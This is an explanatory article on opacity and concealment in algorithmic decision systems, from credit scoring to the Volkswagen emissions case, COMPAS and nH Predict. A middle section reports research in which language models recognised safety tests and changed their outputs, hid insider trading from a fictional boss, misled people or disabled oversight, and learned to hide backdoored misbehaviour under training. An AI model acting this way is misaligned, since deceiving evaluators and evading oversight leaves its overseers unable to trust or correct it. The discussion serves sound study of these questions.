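# Black-box decision systems: opacity, concealment and the explanations that can be demanded

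## What a black-box decision system is, and who asks it for reasons

A decision system is a procedure, usually a computer program, that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a score or a verdict, such as whether to grant a loan or offer an interview. It is a black box to anyone who can observe its inputs and outputs but does not know how it gets from one to the other. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends on the person, and the same program can be opaque to an applicant but clear to the engineer who wrote it. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such systems, and people have wanted reasons from them for about as long as they have existed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial component for explaining its output.

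A system usually involves two parties, the provider that builds it and the deployer that uses it to make decisions about people. A bank that buys its credit model from a software firm is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. If the bank bought its model, the loan officer may know little more about how it works than the customer does.

### From the facts of a case to a decision

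A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. It cannot observe this on the day of the application, so it records features that tend to go along with repayment, such as salary or the share of available credit in use. The full list of features is written x. A learning algorithm then fits a rule to past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. This rule is the decision function f(x), which turns the features into a score, often an estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender approves the application if f(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold, and refuses it otherwise.

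The data don't determine the threshold. A low one admits more borrowers who will default, and a high one turns away more who would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the choice an ethical one for that reason. Their account also shows how a refusal can go wrong. The lender may have stored a false salary. The salary may be right, but the function may give a wrong estimate of how often people with such features repay. Or the record and the estimate may both be correct, and this applicant would have repaid anyway. If the chance of repayment is 40 percent, four in ten such people repay.

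The function is also only one part of the system. Martens and colleagues note that a working system may combine several models with business rules and blacklists. If a bank refuses everyone on its blacklist regardless of their score, explaining how the score was calculated does not explain the refusal.

Some learned functions are hard to follow because of their size. The card-fraud model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) consists of 250 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the payment, up to six questions deep. One payment can pass through up to 1,500 questions, and its score is the sum of 250 numbers drawn from up to 16,000 possible values. Each step is simple, but nobody can hold the whole process in mind. The system has 200 milliseconds to score a payment and explain the result. Opacity is the condition of being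 hard for a given person to understand or inspect. Complexity is one cause, and a company's refusal to disclose its formula is another.

Size is one technical obstacle. Another is that the effect of one fact can depend on another fact, which an example with only two facts is enough to show.

### A loan with two facts

Suppose a bank looks at a steady income (A = 1 if the applicant has one, otherwise 0) and at savings (B = 1 if they come to at least 10 thousand, otherwise 0). Its decision function is

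f = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

and approval needs a score of 0.6. Only four kinds of applicant exist:

| Steady income (A) | Savings of at least 10 (B) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | approve |

An applicant with a steady income and no savings scores 0.5, and the bank refuses her. Savings would add 0.5 to her score but only 0.1 to the score of someone without a steady income, because the term 0.4AB applies only when both facts hold. Without that term the function would be additive, meaning that each fact would add a fixed number of points whatever else was true of the person. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, observe that theoretical guarantees for the usual explanation algorithms cover simple functions of about this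 sort, whereas people need explanations most for complex ones. A reader can list every case for two yes-or-no facts, but a table for thirty would have more than a billion rows.

### Kinds of explanation

The loan function is an interpretable model because a person can follow the actual calculation behind each output, here 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. That person may need training. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) counts logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for turning features into a probability, as interpretable because someone who knows machine learning can understand it.

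Germany's biggest credit agency, SCHUFA, uses a score that takes less schooling than that to understand. It introduced the score on 17 March 2026 and cut the inputs from about 250 data points to twelve criteria, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA adds up the points for the twelve criteria to give a score from 100 to 999. For the age of the oldest credit card, for instance, a person with no card gets 24 points, a person whose oldest card is less than six months old gets none, and a person whose oldest card is at least 15 years old gets 81.

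A bank whose model consists of several hundred trees has no such sum to show. It has to give a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision without changing the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a bank in India, where the Reserve Bank requires lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing. The letter could give the feature that mattered most in a local approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer wrote afterwards. In the two-fact example, a program without access to the formula could resubmit the application with B set to 1, get an approval, and report that savings of 10 thousand would have been enough.

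That report is a local explanation because it concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes the function over all cases, for example, that this bank approves everyone who has both a steady income and savings of at least 10 thousand, and nobody else.

A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. "Your savings are below 10 thousand" is faithful for the refused applicant. "Your income is not steady enough" is unfaithful because her income raised her score, though it is what people expect a bank to write. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) calls explanations plausible if they look reasonable to people, whether or not they match the model's workings. Martens and colleagues give a similar example from credit scoring, in which an explanation cites employment stability although the model does not use it. Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Shanklin,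 Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the function, not the applicant's finances. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and the bank's formula can help answer only the first question. The formula may use savings because savers in the old data happened to repay, whatever the cause. Oh and Jin (2026) generalize this point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Checking predictions against outcomes tests whether a model is reliable, and checking an explanation against the model tests whether the explanation is faithful, but neither test shows that the model works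 the way the world does.

### Who asks, and for what

Early lists of the people who want explanations had no separate category for those affected by a decision. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) distinguished developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and counted both a company's director and its clients as users. In 2025, *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (XAI is short for explainable AI) listed affected parties separately from users, developers, deployers and regulators. For decisions about people, the four askers who matter most are the applicant, the professional who works with the output, the developer, and the regulator or judge.

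**The applicant** may accept the refusal and ask what she could change to get the loan, which is a request for recourse. Or she may think the bank has made a mistake and want grounds to challenge it, which is contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the applicant presumes that the decision is valid or that it may be wrong. In the example, recourse is the advice to save 10 thousand. That advice is useless to an applicant who already has 12 thousand in an account the bank failed to record. She needs to see that the bank entered B = 0. Freiesleben and colleagues think a false entry should overturn a decision by the lender's own standards, as should neglected facts about the person that would reverse the verdict and conflicting predictions from other equally well-supported models.

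Recourse is harder to provide than it seems because it concerns a future decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whom a bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She works out that with a pay rise she could save the difference in two years, and she assumes that being 34 and earning more won't spoil the result. With a complex decision function, either change could. She wants to know how the bank will treat a later application, but the advice describes only a single point of the current function.

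Contesting a decision poses a different difficulty, because the bank has no interest in helping. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) stresses that the two sides are adversaries here, and that a decision-maker with many correct explanations can give the ones that are useless for a challenge. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for a much smaller sum, but withholds the equally correct explanation that she would have got it if she were a man.

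**The professional user**, such as a doctor or a credit analyst, has to decide when to rely on the output. A doctor who is getting to know a risk-assessment program wants an overview of it, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) points out, but when she is seeing a patient she wants the reasoning behind that patient's result. She would check whether the diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. An unfaithful explanation could lead her to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

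An analyst explaining a declined loan must also choose whom to compare the applicant with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), heavy use of revolving credit becomes the largest factor in one refusal when the comparison group is successful applicants whose histories of late payment are closer to the applicant's, even though the applicant's record and the model are unchanged. American credit rules mention several comparison groups as acceptable, so an analyst could defend more than one answer.

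**Developers** look for faults, which show up across many cases. The 250-tree fraud model has a precision of 0.71, so about 29 of every 100 payments it flags are legitimate. Its engineers want to know whether those false alarms cluster around certain kinds of shop or certain places, and whether a feature's weight has drifted since training. They would learn almost nothing about either from a letter that accurately explained one flagged payment to a cardholder. In the loan example, a developer would ask whether the term 0.4AB reflects how borrowers behave or an accident of the training data.

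**A regulator or judge** asks whether the decision was lawful. This partly means reconstructing how it was made, so the compliance staff and regulators in the fraud case want logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also means checking whether the decision used forbidden grounds. The loan formula doesn't include sex, age or ethnic origin, but a savings requirement may still disadvantage young people more. Checking whether it does requires data on who applies and who fails, because the formula alone isn't enough to tell.

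The one faithful sentence, "your savings are below 10 thousand", gives the applicant with a steady income something she can act on. It does not tell the analyst how often people who score 0.5 repay, and it gives the developer and the judge one case when they need thousands. It does not help every applicant either, since a person with neither savings nor a steady income could receive the same true sentence, save for years, reapply and score 0.3. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) documents this pattern in a case based on American housing rules. A language model correctly explained that an application had failed because the family's assets exceeded $100,000, but an applicant who fixed that problem would have been refused again on another ground. Citing both grounds would have shown her what she had to change to be accepted.

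Giving everybody the full calculation does not solve the problem either, as the German SCHUFA score shows. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that its advice centres received between March and May 2026. These are striking individual cases and can't show how common such complaints are. One customer could not tell which factors had lowered his rating or how to raise it. Another asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A table of points can show him how many he lost by moving house, but not why moving should count at all, and Górski argues that a right to explanation has to cover that sort of justification too. Customers also can't be sure that the lender used the published calculation. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only around 25 percent of the companies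 that used its older industry scores have moved to the new one, so a customer may add up her twelve numbers correctly while the lender looks at a different score.

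## How opacity differs from concealment

Suppose a customer adds up her twelve SCHUFA numbers, gets a good total, and is still refused. The lender may have used a model whose workings nobody there can follow, or somebody at the lender may know exactly why it refused her and prefer not to tell. The letter could be identical in both cases, but her options differ, because a court can order the lender to disclose a reason it has but cannot obtain one that nobody has worked out.

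### Forms of opacity

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) starts from a definition by Humphreys, a philosopher of science, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about it that is relevant to what she can conclude from it. Durán and Formanek narrowed this to the steps of a justification, so that a process is opaque to her if she cannot access and survey those steps. Müller welcomes the change because people who ask why a bank refused them want to know what justified the refusal as well as what caused it.

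Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), which later classifications build on, sorts opacity by three causes. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose. People may lack the technical training to read its code. Machine learning may also produce a rule whose scale and mathematics do not match the way people reason. Burrell illustrates this mismatch with a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Such a network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which weights and adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before. A person explaining how she recognises an 8 would mention its two loops. The network's weights are not divided up by such features, and even an engineer who can print out every weight cannot give that kind of explanation.

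While the bank keeps its two-fact formula secret, a customer can't see how the bank decides. If the bank publishes the formula as program code, she may not be able to read it, but a friend who programs could help. If the bank then switches to several hundred decision trees and publishes those too, even the friend can't help. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which mainly concerns soldiers, distinguishes systems that are opaque only in practice, to users without the right skills, from systems that perhaps no human can understand, including their developers.

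Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output and whether they could find out. Under "shallow" opacity, the people affected do not know, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. Under "standard" opacity, the analysts do not know either, and neural networks are the usual example. Under "deep" opacity, the analysts could not possibly know. Here "deep" refers to what a body of data might one day reveal, not to deep neural networks. A bank that releases an anonymised customer file can test it against every known method of identifying people, but not against methods that nobody has invented or other files that someone may later combine with it. Deep opacity therefore undermines promises of anonymity and requests for informed consent. It is less of an obstacle to explaining a refusal, because a refusal is a finished calculation on a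 fixed set of facts.

Shallow opacity resembles Burrell's secrecy but covers more cases. For example, if a bank could look up why it refused a customer but never bothers to, the decision is shallowly opaque to her even though the bank isn't hiding anything.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, extends Burrell's list from single programs to the public bodies that oversee them. At one end is COMPAS, a statistical model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess it if its maker did not withhold it as a trade secret. The American regulator of medical devices has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use machine learning. It could review each of them but struggles to keep up with them all. At the far end is "adversarial" opacity, which arises when a governed system detects an inspection and responds to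 it. Rost cites research in which advanced language models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 percent accuracy and adjusted their outputs. An evaluator with full access to such a model's weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what it will do after the test.

Rost was the only person to rate the six cases behind this scheme and offers the results as hypotheses for others to check. The label "adversarial opacity" also combines opacity with concealment, which are better kept apart. A model is equally complicated whether or not it is being inspected, so if its behaviour changes because of an inspection, complexity can't be the whole explanation.

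### What concealment adds

To conceal information is to withhold or misrepresent it because of the effect that disclosure is expected to have on the inspector, who may be an applicant, an auditor or a judge. Someone or something must have the information for it to be concealed.

One way to test whether a bank is concealing the real reason for its decision is to ask what it would tell the applicant if it were certain that she would neither complain nor sue, whatever its letter said. If it would then give the real reason, it has been concealing it. If it would still omit the reason because its standard form has room for one line, it has merely been unhelpful.

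The definition leaves open whether the concealment is wrong. A bank may conceal its fraud checks from customers because some of them would use the details to evade the checks, and most people would want it to do so. Concealment also does not always involve deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out the standard philosophical view that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, which a person can do by omission or with a feint as well as with a lie. A bank that writes "we do not disclose our criteria" conceals them openly, without causing the customer to believe anything false.

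The most useful question for telling opacity from concealment is who could give the reason for a decision. If an engineer at the provider could give it in a sentence, the customer's difficulty is reaching the engineer. If no one could, nobody is concealing that reason, although somebody may be concealing other things. It also helps to ask what more access or effort would achieve. Access is enough when the file is readable but withheld, whereas someone who already has the file and can't make sense of it needs better methods or a simpler model.

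A change in behaviour during an inspection, or in someone's account of that behaviour, is evidence of concealment only if the inspection itself caused it. Cars emit different amounts of gas in a laboratory and on a mountain road regardless of who is measuring, so an inspector has to keep other conditions as steady as possible. An account that stays the same is only weak evidence against concealment, because an organisation that hides a fact from everybody will tell everybody the same story.

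### Four cases

| Case | Who could answer | What more access would give | Change under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scorecard | Anyone with the table | Nothing further | No |
| Volkswagen's emissions software | Engineers at the company | A short, readable rule | Yes |
| Openly released neural network | Nobody in full | Nothing, since everyone has the weights | No |
| Complex model whose owner gives false reasons | Nobody in full, but the owner knows that its reasons are false | Proof that the reasons are false | The account may change |

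The calculation in SCHUFA's scorecard is neither opaque nor concealed. But a lender that keeps using an older score without saying so may still be concealing which score it used.

Volkswagen's emissions software was hidden, but its rule was simple enough to follow without mathematics once known. In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a program that recognised official emissions tests, which take place on rollers in a laboratory and follow a fixed pattern. According to the agency, the program detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full during a test and reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The program's effect on inspectors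 also explains why it existed, since it would have had no use without official tests.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 without reading any code, by putting measuring equipment into cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Outsiders can often compare a system's behaviour inside and outside the official test even when its owner won't cooperate. Here the comparison showed that something was wrong, but not yet what it was.

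An openly released network is opaque even though its weights are not concealed. Anyone can download them and repeat the calculation behind any output, yet nobody, including the provider, can fully interpret the billions of multiplications involved. The provider is not withholding a better explanation. Concealment always concerns a particular piece of information, so a provider can release the weights and still conceal other things, such as the training data.

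**The complex model with false reasons** combines opacity with concealment. Take a bank that scores applicants with several hundred trees and tells one applicant that it refused her because of an unstable employment history, which the model does not use. Nobody at the bank could state everything that went into her score, but somebody there knows that employment history played no part. She can show that the letter is false with only the list of inputs, which is far easier to read than the trees. If the bank had instead bought a program to write its letters and sincerely believed what it produced, the letter would be just as false and would harm her just as much, but the bank would be careless instead of secretive. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence of what the bank's staff knew when they sent the letter, because its wording can't settle the question.

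### Whether a system itself can conceal

At Volkswagen, people decided on the concealment and the software carried it out. Whether a learned system could conceal something by itself depends partly on what deception is, and researchers often don't define it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 percent of which gave no formal definition.

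Functional accounts define deception by its effects. Park and colleagues (2024), whose definition Shkolnikov (2026) discusses in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. They do not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. *AI Deception* (2025) also sets intentions aside and describes an exchange in which the receiver of a signal forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that benefits the signaller. Evidence of deception in this sense can come entirely from outside the system. An evaluator could let a hundred customers talk to a sales program, ask them afterwards what they believe about the fees, compare their answers with the contract and see who gains from the mistakes.

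Volkswagen's cars regularly gave inspectors a false belief about their emissions, and the inspectors approved the cars. Who counts as the signaller depends on how deception is defined. On the account in *AI Deception*, it has to be Volkswagen, because the company benefited and the engine's control unit did not.

Some accounts of deception also require intent. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward and colleagues (2023) hold that a system deceives if it intentionally causes a false belief in something that it does not itself believe. They try to make both belief and intent testable. A system believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true. It intends an outcome if the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They check this by supposing that the outcome was guaranteed and asking whether a different action would then have served the system just as well. Suppose a program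 that sells used cars writes "one previous owner" when its records list three, and the buyer would have believed this anyway. If leaving the sentence out would then have served the program equally well, this suggests that it wrote the sentence to produce the belief. If the program would still have had reason to write the sentence, perhaps because it reproduces a phrase common in advertisements, the false belief was a by-product.

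*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defends talk of a program's beliefs, which some readers will see as a category mistake. Its defence is pragmatic and borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. A stricter standard would require some structure inside the system that represents the statement. The paper prefers the looser standard and accepts that strategic deception is hard to discuss without any talk of mental states.

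Shkolnikov shows how easily behaviour can mislead an observer about its cause. A machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to admit it, will trade and deny it a quarter of the time. This looks like a cover-up, although the two tosses are unconnected. Park and colleagues' word "systematic" presumably rules out this machine. Weighting the coins so that it trades and denies it more often would make the machine look worse without giving it anything to gain from what people believe.

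A language model can appear to be hiding an answer that it hasn't yet chosen. In a guessing game, a user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret, asks some questions, and then has the model reveal the number. A language model computes a score for every possible next word, and the program around it either takes the top-scoring word or draws one at random, weighted by the scores. Shkolnikov proposes taking the top-scoring word every time until the reveal and drawing at random only for the final answer. Every run is then identical until the reveal, yet the answers can differ. The model therefore can't have been keeping a particular number secret in each run, because the differences between runs arise only at the end. Anyone who accuses a system of concealment must first show that it had an answer to hide.

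Random sampling can also lead a model to give a false reply occasionally, even when it scores the truthful one much higher. Shkolnikov therefore checks which reply scores higher, and then whether a false reply brings any advantage. In a simulated stock market, a model that made an illegal trade keeps its gains by denying it, whereas a model that made no trade gains nothing by confessing to one. A model that favours false answers equally in both situations is unreliable, but if it favours them only when it gains from them, the advantage of misleading someone probably helps to explain them.

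Researchers differ on where a model's aim to deceive comes from. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then left the tip out of its report to a fictional boss. Nobody had told it to lie, but the experimenters had given it the role and the pressure to perform, and changes to their instructions greatly altered how often it made the trade. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiment does not show a deceptive aim originating in the model. Starace and colleagues, discussing similar findings, stress that no researcher had made deception an objective. They cite tests in which several 2024 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misled people or disabled oversight. Both readings can be accurate, because a person can give a model a goal without telling it to pursue that goal dishonestly.

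A clerk who hides a file on orders is still concealing it, so concealment does not depend on where the aim came from. A system could therefore conceal something if it contains the information and its output varies with what the inspector would learn. To demonstrate this, researchers have to find the information in the system's internal activity, independently of its answers, and also change what the recipient knows to see whether the answers change. Shkolnikov tested two families of openly available models and reports that some interventions showed the recipient's knowledge affecting the preference for a deceptive answer, while other results that looked deceptive had no such mechanism behind them. The study is a preprint by one researcher and used guessing and trading games, so it supports the possibility of concealment but provides little evidence of how often it happens.

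Most systems that decide about loans are unlikely to behave differently during an audit. A fraud model with 250 trees receives the details of a payment and returns a number, and those details don't ordinarily indicate whether an auditor is watching. But Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, which also seemed an innocent input, to help detect emissions tests. An auditor can therefore check which inputs would differ between a test and normal use.

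People who mainly want protection can often stop at the functional account. Starace and colleagues apply it to research, which they would classify by the harm it could do rather than by the researcher's intentions, much as laboratories classify microbes. The customer who misunderstood the fees needs the contract corrected whether or not the sales program intended anything. Intention matters more for prediction. A fault that produces one false sentence may disappear when engineers correct the sentence, while a system that selects whatever misleads the inspector may switch to a different sentence. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment that points this way, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared and then tried to train the behaviour out. The behaviour survived, and training on examples meant to provoke it taught the models to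 hide it better.

### Two objections

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) complicates the distinction between opacity and concealment. It starts from the premise that decision-makers' interests differ from those of the society they are supposed to serve. Designers may therefore choose a technically opaque system for a task that a transparent one could perform nearly as well. On this view, a bank that replaces a readable scorecard with several hundred decision trees because nobody will be able to check them has hidden its reasons as effectively as if it had refused to disclose them.

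The objection is right that opacity can be deliberate. The bank in the example can't withhold a full account of why the trees refused each applicant, because it doesn't have one, but it does know why it bought the trees. It probably compared them with the old scorecard, and if they were hardly more accurate, accuracy is a weak explanation for the purchase. Keeping that comparison from a regulator who might object is ordinary concealment, and the regulator can demand to see it.

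A bank that doesn't have the reasons for its refusals can still be at fault. Müller points out that criminal law judges people by what they should have known as well as by what they believed, and a bank that arranged its own ignorance is open to the same criticism. But opacity needs a different remedy from concealment, because ordering the bank to disclose reasons it doesn't have would achieve nothing. A regulator who wants a reason for each refusal has to require a different model.

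A second worry is that opacity makes concealment harder to detect. An owner who chooses not to explain a decision can claim that the machine can't be explained, and an outsider may be unable to tell the difference. Volkswagen did something similar after the road measurements of 2014, when it told regulators for more than a year that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the excess emissions. Engines are complicated enough for this to have been believable. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation.

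If "black box" covers everything about a system, a bank can truthfully say that the decision trees in its credit model are too complex to interpret and use that as an excuse for silence about the rest. This is a good reason for suspicion and for distinguishing opacity from concealment. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* regards what an owner deliberately hides as more suspicious than what is technically inscrutable. Even with a very complex model, the bank can disclose which facts it feeds in, where it set the threshold, whether it keeps a blacklist and how often the model has been wrong.

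The claim that nobody understands the model also weakens the case for keeping outsiders away from it. An independent auditor with the same access would start at little disadvantage to engineers who can't follow the trees themselves, and if the engineers can follow them, the bank has an explanation to give. An outsider can't always tell which is true, and internal documents or testimony under oath may be the only way to find out who could have explained the model. But she can ask for simpler things before settling that, such as the list of facts that go into the trees. The bank may be truthful in saying that several hundred trees are too many to explain, but that is no reason to withhold the list.

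## Secrecy by the organisations that use decision systems

A bank can't justify withholding the list of facts behind its credit scores by pointing to the size of its model. Organisations usually argue that people would cheat if they knew the criteria, or that competitors would copy the system. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, by the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, New York City's school officials use both arguments to keep parents from seeing how the admissions lottery works. The lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Parents can't influence the random numbers, so the worry about cheating can justify, at most, keeping the priority rules secret.

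### When the usual grounds hold

**Gaming** means changing what a system measures to get a better decision than one deserves. Suppose the bank with the two-fact formula announces that it wants savings of at least 10 thousand. An applicant could game the formula by borrowing the money from her brother for a week, showing the bank her balance and then paying him back. If she saved up the money over two years instead, she would probably be a safer borrower. If she already had 12 thousand in an account that the bank had overlooked, the announcement would help her correct the bank's mistake.

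Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions all hold. The measure must be a loose proxy for what the organisation cares about, people must be able to change the disclosed facts, the change must be easy, and it must improve the score without making the person more deserving. A loan applicant can't change her age, for example, or easily acquire ten years of punctual repayments, or alter the data on which the bank trained its model.

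A charity that wants committed staff might look for applicants who have done ten hours of volunteering, which anyone can fit into a weekend. If it instead looked for ten hours a week over five years, it could safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would volunteer that much just to get the job. Accurate measures are usually hard to game for this reason, but there are exceptions. If the police identify gang members by watching who enters a certain house, the method may work almost perfectly until the gang finds out and moves.

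Deployers' case for secrecy is strongest when a measure is fairly accurate, easy to fake and hard to replace. A tax office that published its triggers for an audit would help some people stay just below them. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret measure is sometimes the best that society can get, but they want the organisation to justify withholding each particular fact, and they look at whether its behaviour fits its argument. A lender that already approves many people who later default evidently tolerates undeserved approvals, so its fear of gaming is less believable.

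The argument for **trade secrecy** is that firms won't pay to develop better systems if competitors can copy them immediately. This is a good argument when a firm has spent its own money on an accurate product, sells it to many customers and could lose them to a cheaper copy before recovering the cost. It is much weaker when a public body builds a system itself or pays a contractor to build one to order, because the public has already paid for the development. A patent, copyright or a head start may also protect the developer well enough without secrecy.

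Secrets about decision systems can also last unusually long. Competitors can normally buy a product, take it apart and work out how it was made, and trade secret law allows this. A lending system is harder to work out because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender has the repayment records a rival would need. The public can't easily judge the quality of these systems, so Cofone and Strandburg doubt that the market will reward good ones unless developers disclose how well they perform. Developers could publish an error rate while revealing almost nothing about how to build the model.

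Technical complexity excuses an organisation only from giving a readable account of the calculation, and only if a readable model would have performed clearly worse. The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model varies, and Cofone and Strandburg say it is often small.

### Proxies and the mistakes they produce

An organisation could weigh these considerations honestly and still favour itself. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who can't fully observe what the agent does. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and count private lenders and employers as its agents along with government agencies. They argue that laws on discrimination and consumer protection already give firms duties towards the public, although a bank's shareholders might say that the bank works for them. They acknowledge that people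 disagree about how far those duties should go. Their point about incentives is persuasive even without the principal-agent label, because an organisation that pays for accuracy but doesn't suffer from most of the errors is likely to invest too little in it.

The organisation's most important choice is its proxy, the thing it measures in place of what it wants to know. Savings, for example, are a proxy for future repayment. An employer with a thousand competent applicants and twenty vacancies loses hardly anything if its screening program rejects hundreds of good candidates, but it wastes an interview on every bad candidate who gets through. Amazon trained a program to screen CVs and found that it disadvantaged women. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that data on past employees probably seemed a safe way to avoid unsuitable candidates, and that a company with plenty of applicants had little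 to lose from wrongly rejecting women.

Public officials have similar incentives. People will blame a judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but if the judge detains someone who would not have committed one, nobody can identify the mistake. A risk score that leads to too many detentions could therefore suit the court well.

Choices like these affect the error profile, which gives the rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals for each group of people. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong in 10 percent of all cases but is right about 97 percent of one group and only 65 percent of another. If the first group has 780 people and the second has 220, the system makes about 23 mistakes in the larger group and 77 in the smaller. An organisation can publish its error profile without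 disclosing code or giving dishonest applicants anything to exploit. Cofone and Strandburg would make publication compulsory for important decisions. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group, the organisation would have to justify the imbalance or disclose more. They would also treat an organisation's failure to estimate its error rates as a warning sign.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known example of a decision system that outsiders have examined without having its formula. It uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, keeps the weighting secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among those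 who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those with high scores and 20 percent of those with low scores are later rearrested. If the first group has 50 high scores, 60 of its members are not rearrested, and 20 of those 60, or a third, had high scores. If the second group has 20 high scores, 72 of its members are not rearrested, and 8 of those 72, or a ninth, had high scores. A given score means the same risk in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are three times as likely to have had a high score in the first group as in the second.

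Cofone and Strandburg say that unequal errors of this kind strongly suggest a principal-agent problem. The errors are weaker evidence than that, because a score can produce unequal errors for groups with different rearrest rates even when nobody has been careless or self-interested. This doesn't clear COMPAS, since rearrest is a proxy for crime and depends on where the police make arrests. The imbalance is a good reason to demand an explanation from the vendor and the courts that use the score, as Cofone and Strandburg propose.

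### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers such as UnitedHealth administer the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. In July 2019 naviHealth began managing the care that some UnitedHealth members received after leaving hospital, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the firm the following year. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which draws on past cases to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. In 2023 the estate of a member named Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program instead of doctors to deny cover.

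UnitedHealth Group disputes this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff to arrange home care or order safety equipment before a patient leaves. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only doctors can deny it. The company employs about 122 doctors as medical directors and maintains that they assess each patient individually without relying on the program. It also argues that checking whether care is necessary is part of an insurer's job, because Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs.

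However, UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators also use the predictions to help decide when to review a patient's stay. If earlier reviews mean that more cases go to a doctor who may end the patient's cover, the program could increase denials even though doctors make the decisions.

A report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee in October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* cites more direct evidence from the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers set clinical staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, which would make the prediction close to a limit on the length of stay.

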